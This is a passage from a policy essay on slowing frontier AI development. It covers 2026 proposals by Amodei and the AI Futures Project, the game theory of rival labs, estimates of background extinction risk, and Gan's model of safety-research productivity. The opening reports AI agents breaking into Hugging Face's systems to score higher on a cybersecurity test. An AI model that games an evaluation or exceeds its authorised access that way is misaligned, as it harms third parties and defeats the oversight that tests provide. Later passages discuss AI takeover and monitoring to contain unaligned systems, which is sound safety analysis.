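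The statement came after AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training.

People can sign such a request without agreeing on how fast safety improves, because the option to slow down is worth having if extra time has a fair chance of being valuable. Nate Soares thought the statement's wording was far too mild. It opens by saying that a better future with AI is "not guaranteed", while Soares says experts disagree over whether AI has a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90 percent. He argued that if engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, the authorities would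 close it immediately.

Amodei's position hardened during the year. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory testing of powerful models and for government power to block unsafe releases. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wanted companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that more capable agents like those in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage.

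Amodei believes "an extra year or two" of alignment work before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers, whereas today's models offer almost endless material for study. Like Bostrom, he expects safety research to be most productive when researchers have advanced systems to examine, but he wants to gain the time by slowing development rather than halting it.

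In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* added proposals for legislation, including a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei would also let regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though he doesn't say what the thresholds should be. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

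In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström considers a 14-day wait per generation of models absurdly short. Häggström supposes that humans will lose control after six more generations, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days. The legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would instead add 360 to 540 days, which is close to the lower end of the time Amodei hopes to gain. The real delay would be shorter because human researchers and older models could keep improving AI during each wait.

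The AI Futures Project has worked out in more detail what a government could require. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers four options for American companies:

- a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies devote all their computing power to running existing models for customers;
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies must publish, which leaves 5 percent for making AI more capable;
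- a rule that companies may use a model in their own AI research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months;
- a limit on the existential risk that each company may create, with outside assessors to estimate it.

The project considers a risk limit the best option if governments can run it well. Fixed shares of computing power add time mostly while AI is still fairly weak, but time is more valuable later, when AI is both more dangerous and more useful for safety research. A risk limit also rewards companies for choosing safer methods. But it depends on the judgement of assessors, whom companies will try to influence and whom a hostile government could use against a company it disliked. Fixed shares of computing power are easier to check.

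To illustrate the risk limit, the project assumes that going from AI that can do all programming to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task would take 18 months at full speed. It puts the risk of an irreversible AI takeover during a full-speed race at 75 percent, and estimates that regulation could reduce this to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, it converts the 40 percent figure into a limit of roughly 1 percent a month. If that limit applies to each company separately, the combined risk reaches 40 percent after about 17 months. Extending the dangerous period to two or three years would therefore require a stricter limit to keep the risk at that level.

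The project thinks domestic regulation can cause a delay of at most about a year. A fall of 35 percentage points in that time would be more than 40 times what the stricter of Carlsmith's tests requires, although part of it would come from safer methods rather than the delay. The project presents these figures as examples and says it is highly uncertain about them, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for a year's delay not to be worthwhile.

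An international agreement could allow a much longer slowdown. In the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, not a forecast, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries trace almost all AI chips and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. They then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities.

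In the mid-2030s they stop advancing AI once it is about as able as the best human experts. They plan to spend up to about ten years using huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment, though in the scenario the work is far enough along by about 2040. Guards, monitoring and tightly restricted data connections keep the systems inside their data centres, because nobody can yet be sure the systems are aligned. The plan relies on getting honest and useful safety research out of AI before people fully trust it. If that works, a single year could produce more research than humans could do in centuries, but ten years would achieve far less if it doesn't.

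Yudkowsky and Soares expect little progress on alignment from current human or AI researchers. As Carlsmith describes their view, people are not intelligent enough to solve the problem, so the world should ban advanced AI and use the time to enhance human intelligence. More capable humans could then work on alignment.

On this view, another year of ordinary research achieves almost nothing, so a test that considers only a one-year delay would never favour waiting, even though a long ban could be right. Suppose the chance of building superintelligence safely is 5 percent today and stays there for 40 years, until enhanced researchers raise it to 50 percent. With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of success after waiting 40 years is about 48 percent.

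The argument's weak point is its assumption that the breakthrough will come. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade even with help from AI, because scientists would have to develop the methods, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the research. The enhanced people might also seek power for themselves. He prefers to use the time for alignment research on actual AI systems and rejects the idea that safety researchers should give up technical work and campaign only for a ban.

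Carlsmith also discusses a draft international treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025) that aims purely at halting further progress, with the United States and China both joining voluntarily. Governments could agree to such a halt without estimating how fast safety research will go, but they would need that estimate to decide when to end the halt.

### Will rivals slow down too?

The main practical objection to all these plans is that a country or company that slows down will lose to one that does not. Political leaders have given this objection some support. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". But the two governments have cooperated a little. Amodei's November essay welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline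 with China for reporting AI incidents.

Carlsmith argues that the incentives in the race may discourage cooperation less than those in a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In Carlsmith's example, a country believes that the risk of extinction is 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first and 60 percent if a rival does. If both go slowly, the eventual risk is 10 percent, and if humanity survives, neither side dominates the world.

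Whether the country should rush depends on how it values these outcomes. Let a world that it leads be worth 1, a world that its rival leads 0.5, and extinction 0. A shared world is worth 0.75, halfway between the first two. Carlsmith doesn't give a figure for when both rush, so suppose that each is equally likely to finish first. The country's expected values are then as follows.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
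|---|---|---|
| **Country goes slowly** | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| **Country rushes** | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | half of 0.5 + half of 0.2 = 0.35 |

The country does better by rushing if its rival rushes, because 0.35 is more than 0.2, and by going slowly if its rival goes slowly. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to bring down a stag. Neither side needs an outside authority to keep it from racing if it expects the other to hold back. With these values, a country should go slowly if it thinks its rival is at least 46 percent likely to do the same.

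The result changes if the country dreads its rival's victory. If it values a world led by the rival at only 0.2, it has to be 84 percent confident that the rival will go slowly before going slowly is its own better choice. Below about 0.11, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and going slowly is the worse choice however confident the country is.

The incentives also change if a slowdown does little for safety. With the values in the table, each country does better by holding back when the other does only if going slowly together brings the risk of extinction below about 33 percent. At 40 percent, each would gain by rushing even if the other held back. Whether rivals can cooperate therefore depends partly on how productive safety research is, as well as on trust.

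In some versions of the game, going slowly is best whatever the rival does. Suppose that when both countries rush, both build superintelligence, and either system may independently cause extinction. The chance of survival is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent. If a country values the surviving world at 0.75, rushing against a rushing rival has an expected value of 0.15. Holding back has an expected value of 0.2, because the country doesn't add its own danger to the rival's.

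Carlsmith does not claim that the real incentives favour restraint. A government may not believe that misaligned AI is a serious danger, and if so it will rush and see no point in an agreement. But he warns that assuming the other side will race can be self-fulfilling. In a stag hunt, inspections and public commitments can change what each side does simply by making it more confident that the other will cooperate.

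The United States may also have some room to slow down alone. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that if American companies stopped, China would take about a year to catch up. Much of China's progress comes from using American algorithms and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, so China would have less to copy if American companies slowed down.

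The project adds that American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by foreign governments, so in a race China might get superhuman AI almost as soon as American companies built it. Slowing down while improving security could even lengthen the American lead. The government could also speed up again if China came close to overtaking.

Amodei also wants to protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and acting against theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures allow more time for a domestic slowdown, but they may make an agreement harder to reach. Part of Plan A's appeal to China is that it would replace a race China is losing with an enforced tie.

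The problem is easier for companies within one country, because a law can bind them all. Häggström argues that until such a law exists, a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do. Carlsmith sees some good reasons to drop out of the race, including the chance to spend more on safety research that everyone can use, but the companies that stayed in would still create the danger. A single company's withdrawal therefore does most for safety if it persuades others to withdraw or prompts a government to act.

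### How long before a pause leaks?

Secret projects could cause an agreement to fail even if the main rivals keep to it. Monitoring chips is fairly practical, since only a few companies make the most advanced ones and large data centres are hard to hide. Better algorithms are harder to control because they let people build equally capable AI with fewer chips.

Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half.

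Plan A's designers expect inspectors to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, the rate Ho and colleagues found, a project with 1.5 percent of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in about four years. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project estimates it would take more than a decade before AI trained on hidden chips could give its owner a decisive advantage. Catching up is different from gaining a decisive advantage, but the gap between the two figures is large. For catching up alone to take ten years, the halving time would have to rise to about 20 months.

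Algorithmic progress might slow during a pause, because fewer researchers and chips would be available for experiments. But AI systems that do research could speed it up. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably keep the most dangerous AI from being built for at least a few years by controlling chips, and could tighten its limits as algorithms improved. He doubts that it could do so for decades. Checking that no one was working on better algorithms might require surveillance so intrusive that it would itself be dangerous.

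Plan A also requires companies to publish their AI research, so that inspectors and outside scientists can see what they are doing. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that someone might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted criminal penalties for spreading such discoveries. One of the scenario's authors replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to stricter rules if governments could limit that harm. Another participant pointed out that if only American and Chinese officials knew of such an algorithm, both governments could run it in secret.

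A contributor to the project suggested restricting the supply of chips more heavily while letting algorithms improve, and thought this alone could often gain 15 to 30 years. Fewer chips would slow research as well as training, but would also leave less computing power for the safety research that Plan A depends on.

### Could a pause become permanent?

Some supporters of a slowdown fear the opposite failure, a pause that never ends. One OpenAI employee who signed the July statement promised to fight any permanent pause and warned of "a bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". The worry has some basis, since Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

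The harm from delay depends greatly on its length. At a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, waiting 25 years lowers humanity's chance of survival by about 2.5 percentage points, which is small compared with a large risk from AI. A permanent ban would leave people exposed to the background risk indefinitely, unless they found another way to reduce it. Carlsmith thinks that deciding never to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and he doubts that the world could carry out such a decision.

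Alexander considers early collapse of the agreement the biggest risk of going too slowly. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, before it expired in 2026. Plan A therefore aims to solve alignment within a decade or two. It also presents a delay of more than 25 years, called Plan S, as a serious alternative that might even be better.

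Carlsmith would reduce both dangers by requiring developers to meet safety standards at each new level of capability before continuing, rather than imposing a single long pause. Regulators would weigh the benefits of more time against its drawbacks, and could change the standards if secret projects were catching up.

Rival countries, however, may find it easier to agree on a halt than on the conditions for continuing. To show that its next system was safe, an American company might have to reveal its most valuable methods to an international body. The US government would fear that some of the body's staff would pass them to China, where a secret project could use them. The country in the lead might therefore have to give up its advantage to continue.

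If an agreement broke down before they solved this problem, AI could advance faster than it would have without the pause, because chips would have accumulated in the meantime. The AI Futures Project compares these chips to dry tinder. It proposes that the two countries be able to destroy each other's computing power if the agreement fails, so that neither can gain by quitting the agreement to restart the race.

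## How dangerous is the world without more advanced AI?

Carlsmith's figure for background risk is 0.1 percent a year, and other estimates range from about 0.001 percent to a little over 0.2 percent. Natural events account for almost none of the risk. Forecasters disagree far more about engineered pandemics than about nuclear war, and Ord adds a large allowance for dangers nobody has yet identified.

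### Natural events

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) bases its estimate on how long humans have survived. That record reflects all hazards, including any undiscovered ones, which adding up the risks from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other known hazards would miss.

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a constant extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be 10 percent, so a higher rate is unlikely but possible. Using the roughly 2-million-year record of the genus *Homo* instead lowers the 10 percent bound to 1 in 870,000 a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this last figure, which is the most reassuring of the three, but it relies on the weaker 10 percent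 standard and assumes that earlier human species faced the same risk as ours.

Survivorship bias could distort these estimates, since only a species that survives can study its own past. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors tested this by modelling the time a species needs to become capable of science. If that ability arises by chance in a single step, the bounds on the extinction rate change by less than a factor of two. The change is small because, in a very dangerous world, the few species that became capable of science would mostly have done so quickly, and so would have short histories. The method fails if science always takes close to 200,000 years to appear, but they find this implausible.

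The bound covers only dangers that have stayed constant or fallen, so it excludes nuclear war and applies imperfectly to natural diseases, which modern travel can spread faster. But even the most cautious figure is only 1 in 14,000 a year, or about 0.007 percent.

### Two sets of estimates for man-made risk

There is no comparable record for man-made dangers, so the estimates are judgements. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, gathered the largest collection in a tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives their median estimates for the period to 2100, with AI included. Superforecasters gave a 9 percent chance of a global catastrophe and a 1 percent chance of extinction, while experts gave 20 percent and 6 percent.

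A global catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction means a population below 5,000. Extinction would take a far worse disaster because humans live in so many environments. As the review *Extinction of the human species* explains, the disaster would have to kill almost everyone everywhere and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

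Ord's figures, published in 2020, cover the following century and include permanent collapse of civilisation and permanent dystopia as well as extinction. The table shows both sets of figures as yearly hazards, with the risk spread evenly over 78 years for the tournament and 100 years for Ord.

| Danger | Superforecasters (extinction) | Experts (extinction) | Ord (existential catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|
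| Nuclear war | 0.001% | 0.007% | 0.001% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.0001% | 0.013% | 0.034% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.00002% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| Climate change | no figure | no figure | 0.001% |
| Other environmental damage | no figure | no figure | 0.001% |
| Other and unforeseen man-made dangers | no figure | no figure | 0.054% |
| Sum | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.09% |

The sum of the superforecasters' estimates may be too low. Their median for extinction from all causes is 1 percent, which exceeds the total for the causes they estimated separately. Subtracting their figure for AI, about 0.4 percent, leaves about 0.6 percent for everything else, or 0.008 percent a year. The medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for all causes, so their actual view probably lies between the sum and the 0.6 percent estimate.

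### Nuclear war

Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4 percent and the chance of nuclear extinction at 0.074 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* The 13 nuclear experts gave 8 percent and 0.55 percent, which are about two and seven times as high. Taken at face value, these medians imply that about 1 nuclear catastrophe in 54 would end in extinction by the superforecasters' estimates, and about 1 in 15 by the experts'.

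Estimates of the risk of catastrophe depend on which past events forecasters count. No nuclear attack has killed a tenth of humanity, so many forecasters started from a rate of zero. Others counted the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years and started from that rate. One team noted that this choice alone can change the estimate tenfold or more. Some forecasters counted near misses, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, and guessed how likely each had been to end in war.

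The estimates of extinction risk depend mainly on nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities cools the climate. Some forecasters thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. A war between great powers would probably leave much of the Southern Hemisphere and many remote islands untouched. Ord writes in *The Precipice Revisited* that there is no scientifically known way for a war with present arsenals to cause extinction, and that nobody has a solid account of how it would end civilisation permanently.

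A permanent collapse would not count as extinction in the tournament, but it would be an existential catastrophe. Suppose 1 in 20 nuclear catastrophes led to such a collapse. The superforecasters' 4 percent estimate would then imply a further existential risk of 0.2 percent by 2100, which would more than triple their yearly nuclear hazard to about 0.0035 percent. That is still much smaller than Carlsmith's figure.

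### Engineered pandemics

Estimates differ much more for engineered pathogens. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that superforecasters put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 0.01 percent, while biological experts put it at 1 percent. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from this source at 3.3 percent. The two groups were again closer on global catastrophe, which superforecasters put at 0.8 percent and experts at 3 percent.

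Outsiders can check little of the reasoning behind the hundredfold gap. The organisers feared that a debate about how to exterminate humanity might give someone ideas, so they put the question in a separate survey and didn't ask participants to explain their answers. Only seven biological experts answered the final version. On related questions, participants agreed that more people would become able to make dangerous pathogens, but disagreed about how hard it would be to make one lethal and contagious enough. Many doubted that governments would want a weapon they could not aim, while others pointed to groups that might want to kill everyone.

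The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Their median forecast was that no biological attack would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, and the superforecasters expected slightly more such attacks than the experts did. Williams suggests that the experts may have been thinking of other routes to disaster, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. If so, part of their 1 percent estimate is risk from AI, and delaying more advanced AI would reduce that part.

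### Climate change and the unforeseen

Ord's estimate of the existential risk from climate change, 1 in 1,000 over a century, comes mostly from the chance that warming turns out far worse than expected. That chance has shrunk. Emissions are no longer heading for the most extreme pathway in climate projections, and scientists have narrowed their estimate of the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Ord concludes that the risk is lower than he thought when he wrote the book.

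About three-fifths of Ord's non-AI total comes from two categories that nobody can model well. He puts the risk at 1 in 30 for unforeseen man-made dangers and 1 in 50 for a mixed group that includes nanotechnology, dystopias and radical scientific experiments. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* finds both figures surprisingly high relative to his other estimates. It also questions Ord's remark that each estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three, because errors by a factor of ten or more seem possible.

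Ord was estimating the risk in a century of continued technological progress. If AI would speed up the invention of dangerous new technologies, delaying it would postpone some of the dangers in his total. His estimate of 0.09 percent a year is therefore probably higher than the risk humanity would face during a slowdown, at least if he judged the individual dangers correctly.

### How the choice of forecasters changes a verdict

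Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, shows how much can depend on these figures. Clancy asks whether faster science does more good than harm if it brings forward a biological time of perils, in which small groups can engineer deadly viruses. Clancy expects this period to begin around 2038. To weigh the effects, Clancy compares the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year. In the model, the pause makes later generations slightly poorer and less healthy, but it delays the perils by a year.

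The tournament's forecasters did not estimate the yearly risk during such a period, so Clancy derives it from their other answers. He assumes that an engineered virus can cause extinction only once the perils begin. He also allows for the forecasters' belief that AI might transform the world first, which would lower their estimates of the chance of a pandemic by 2100. The superforecasters' answers then imply an extinction risk of 0.00016 percent a year, and the experts' answers imply 0.023 percent, over 140 times as much.

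Deaths short of extinction do not change the verdict. Science remains worthwhile unless the perils raise everyone's yearly chance of dying by about 0.13 percentage points, and even the experts' figures imply only 0.04. Extinction can change it, because the loss includes the whole future. In the more realistic of Clancy's two versions, a year of science is worth roughly 3 percent of a year of the world's present wellbeing. With the superforecasters' hazard, an extra year of peril cancels that gain if the future is worth

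0.03 / 0.0000016 ≈ 19,000

years of present wellbeing. With the experts' hazard, a future worth only about 95 years is enough. Someone who values the future at 1,000 such years should therefore speed science up if the superforecasters are right and pause it if the experts are.

Clancy thinks there is about a three in four chance that the superforecasters are right, partly because participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. He also notes that the participants most worried about AI gave far higher estimates of the risk from asteroids and volcanoes, which suggests that they are generally pessimistic, and that superforecasters have done somewhat better than specialists in the few comparable studies.

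Later evidence weakens that last reason. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions with answers known by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well on them, and both underestimated progress in AI. Four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

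Both groups' estimates of very small probabilities may be unreliable. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell about a millionfold. An institute employee expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, but nobody had tested this. The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42 percent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and people who already fear extinction may be more likely to join such a tournament.

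### Is background risk rising?

The risk may change while people wait. Ord thinks nuclear risk has risen since he wrote *The Precipice*. Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought nuclear powers closer to war, and he expects arsenals to grow after decades of decline. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 percent of the funding for work on nuclear arms reduction, also withdrew from the field.

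The clearest evidence that existing AI adds to the danger concerns biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving problems in laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

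A slowdown cannot undo this increase, because the systems already exist. Clancy doubts that anyone can keep models out of the wrong hands if they are freely available and lack strong safeguards. He also thinks scientists may have already published the discoveries needed for a biological catastrophe, and that better AI may let more people use them. If so, a slowdown would still help by delaying the next increase.

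The forecasts do not show that extinction risk has risen fivefold. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths would kill about 1 person in 80,000, and starting one may take far less skill than killing everyone. As a pessimistic limit, if the existential risk from engineered pandemics did rise fivefold, Ord's figure for it would go from 0.034 to 0.17 percent a year, and his non-AI total would rise to about 0.23 percent. This probably counts some of the danger twice, since Ord already expected biotechnology to spread.

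Ordinary policy could reverse much of the rise. In a similar scenario, where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the experts put the yearly chance of a large epidemic at 1.25 percent. They lowered their estimate to 0.4 percent if AI companies kept their models proprietary and hard to misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. For nuclear weapons, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* reports that experts expect the risk of catastrophe to fall by 20 percent if nuclear states review their systems for ways an accidental launch could happen.

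Technology short of superintelligence can also help protect against pandemics. Covid vaccines were ready within a year, although experts had expected them to take at least two. Ord is hopeful about genetic sequencing that can detect an unknown pathogen in wastewater, and about filters and ultraviolet light that clean indoor air. These work against both natural and engineered diseases, and research on them gives attackers little help. AI could speed up this research, as it already has for the study of proteins.

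Governments are less certain to pay for it. Clancy points out that medical research responds strongly to a crisis, and that about 5 percent of new scientific papers were soon about Covid. But Ord found later spending on defence against future pandemics disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. The evidence suggests that biological risk will rise over the next few years, and that the size of the rise depends heavily on safeguards governments could adopt now.

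### How long each estimate would justify waiting

The table applies Binder's stopping rule, which weighs background risk against the pace of safety work, to a 20 percent starting risk from AI. It counts only humanity's survival.

| Background risk per year | Basis | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | Superforecasters, nuclear war and pathogens | 530 years | 76 years | 18 years |
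| 0.008% | Superforecasters, everything except AI | 320 years | 55 years | 14 years |
| 0.02% | Experts, nuclear war and pathogens | 230 years | 46 years | 12 years |
| 0.09% | Ord, everything except AI | 88 years | 31 years | 9 years |
| 0.23% | Ord, with pandemic risk five times as high | 7 years | 22 years | 8 years |

If safety research progresses at 10 percent a year, a tenfold change in background risk shifts the best wait by only about 23 years, and every estimate supports waiting at least two decades. Deploying at once would be justified only if background risk reached 2.5 percent a year, more than ten times the highest figure in the table. Background risk matters most when safety research is slow. At 1 percent progress, the best wait is only seven years under the pessimistic figure but centuries under the superforecasters' figures.

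For people who care only about those now alive, the dispute over background existential risk hardly matters. How long they should wait depends mostly on the ordinary death rate, which at about 0.75 percent a year is more than three times the highest estimate of that risk.

The table also exaggerates the practical disagreement, because it gives everyone the same starting risk from AI. The tournament found that people who fear one danger tend to fear the others. Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 10 percent. With that estimate, his background figure and 10 percent progress, the rule gives a wait of about 24 years. With the superforecasters' 0.4 percent for extinction from AI, the wait is between 16 and 36 years, depending on which of their background figures one uses.

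## How dangerous is the transition, and what does delay buy?

Estimates of the risk from advanced AI run from under 1 percent to 75 percent. Decisions about timing depend at least as much on how much each extra year lowers that risk. If a year of research removes most of the danger, even a small risk can justify waiting. If it removes almost nothing, a short delay achieves little, and a large risk is a reason to give up the technology or wait for a breakthrough.

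### Where the estimates come from

All the estimates are judgements, because nobody has built superintelligence. The superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave theirs after four stages of forecasting and discussion. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of published AI researchers, and the forecasting group Samotsvety published an estimate in 2022. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites both the survey and the Samotsvety estimate. Ord's figure is his personal judgement. The AI Futures Project's two figures are weaker evidence than the others, because it chose them "for the sake of example" and attributed them to imagined risk assessors.

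| Source | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
| AI researchers | 5–10% | Extinction or a similarly bad outcome |
| Ord | 10% | Existential catastrophe from AI within a century |
| Samotsvety | 25% | Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 |
| AI Futures Project, regulated development | 40% | Irreversible AI takeover |
| AI Futures Project, full speed | 75% | Irreversible AI takeover |

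The estimates differ partly because they cover different outcomes, since an AI takeover need not kill everyone. It is also hard to say when a takeover becomes irreversible. The AI Futures Project mentions an early threshold, when a company's chief executive can no longer turn off its data centres, and a late one, when more than a billion people have died.

The conditions also differ. The 75 percent figure assumes that AI has already automated programming and that developers then go as fast as they can. The forecasts for 2100 also cover futures in which advanced AI arrives slowly or never. Someone who accepts the 75 percent figure, but gives such a race a 20 percent chance of happening this century and sees no danger otherwise, would put the risk by 2100 at 15 percent.

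Even so, the gap between 0.4 and 75 percent matters less than it seems. Carlsmith's looser test is whether a year of waiting cuts the risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points. To meet it, a year of research would have to remove a quarter of a 0.4 percent risk, but only one part in 750 of a 75 percent risk. Someone who thinks the risk is low but expects a lot from safety research may therefore have more reason to wait than someone who thinks the risk is moderate but doesn't expect much from the research.

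### When slowing down makes things worse

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model in which the productivity of safety research is the main unknown. A company divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. Capability, *F*, runs from 0, when AI can fully automate software engineering, to 1, when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The hazard rate is

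*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *Ḟ*] × e^(−*S*).

*h*(*F*) is the monthly hazard from having AI of capability *F* in use, which is a state risk. The second term is the transition risk, which Gan calls step hazard. It is the hazard per unit of capability gained, *k*(*F*), multiplied by the speed of progress, *Ḟ*. The last factor is the protection from safety knowledge, *S*. Each increase of about 0.69 in *S* halves both hazards.

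If a company slows down and learns nothing about safety, state risk grows because it spends more months at each level of capability, but transition risk stays the same because it still takes the same steps. Suppose the company cuts capability research from 50 percent of its computing power to 7.7 percent, which lengthens the journey from 18 months to 30. If safety research produces nothing, the chance of catastrophe rises from 75 percent to about 80 percent.

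Gan assumes that moving faster does not make each step more dangerous (*ζ* = 1 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's terms), so delay in this model helps mainly by allowing more time for safety research.

The state risk here comes only from AI. Nuclear war and pandemics would add to it, but at Carlsmith's rate they would add about 0.1 percentage points per year of delay, which is negligible beside a 75 percent risk.

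### A month of research, in numbers

To see what the model implies, Gan takes the AI Futures Project's example as given: 18 months at full speed, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe (40 percent under regulation), three companies, and room for about a year's delay. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months, that the most capable AI speeds up research tenfold, and that three quarters of the danger lies in the upper half of the capability scale.

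Progress accelerates so much that AI doesn't reach the halfway point until month 15, so three quarters of the danger falls in the last 3 of the 18 months. The monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20, and a full month at that final rate would carry about a 70 percent risk.

The figure for safety research comes from the difference between 75 and 40 percent. Gan treats regulation as a 12-month pause at the start, during which the company continues its usual safety work and its computing power stays fixed. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative risk of 1.386, and a 40 percent chance to 0.511. The pause adds 0.018 because AI systems remain in use. Research must therefore reduce the later risk from 1.386 to 0.493, or about 36 percent of the original. To do this, each month of research must cut all remaining later hazard by 8.3 percent.

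This rate removes 64 percent of the danger over a year. That is far higher than the 10 percent a year in many of the earlier examples, and close to the 70 percent a year that Bostrom assumes for the first months after developers have a finished system to study.

Gan derived the 8.3 percent from two example figures, not measurements, by attributing the whole difference between them to a year of ordinary research. The AI Futures Project, however, expects part of the benefit of regulation to come from safer designs and closer monitoring. If research accounted for only half of the fall in cumulative risk, the same calculation would give about 3.3 percent a month.

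### Learning first

Gan then asks whether a regulator could promise two things at once. The first is that the hazard never exceeds 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The second is that AI never reaches a level of capability more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot take the lead.

Without safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final system would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research would have to halve it nearly six times. Even if the company put all its computing power into safety, it would learn only 2.7 times as fast as usual, because Gan assumes that extra computing power brings diminishing returns. Each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole task 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, so whatever its plan, it cannot keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed.

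A workable plan must also leave computing power for developing the AI. In Gan's plan, the company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follows the original 18-month path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to safety.

This plan keeps both promises if research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed, so that each month of it removes at least about 5.8 percent of later hazard. The remaining chance of catastrophe is 8 percent at that minimum and 2 percent at the assumed productivity. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

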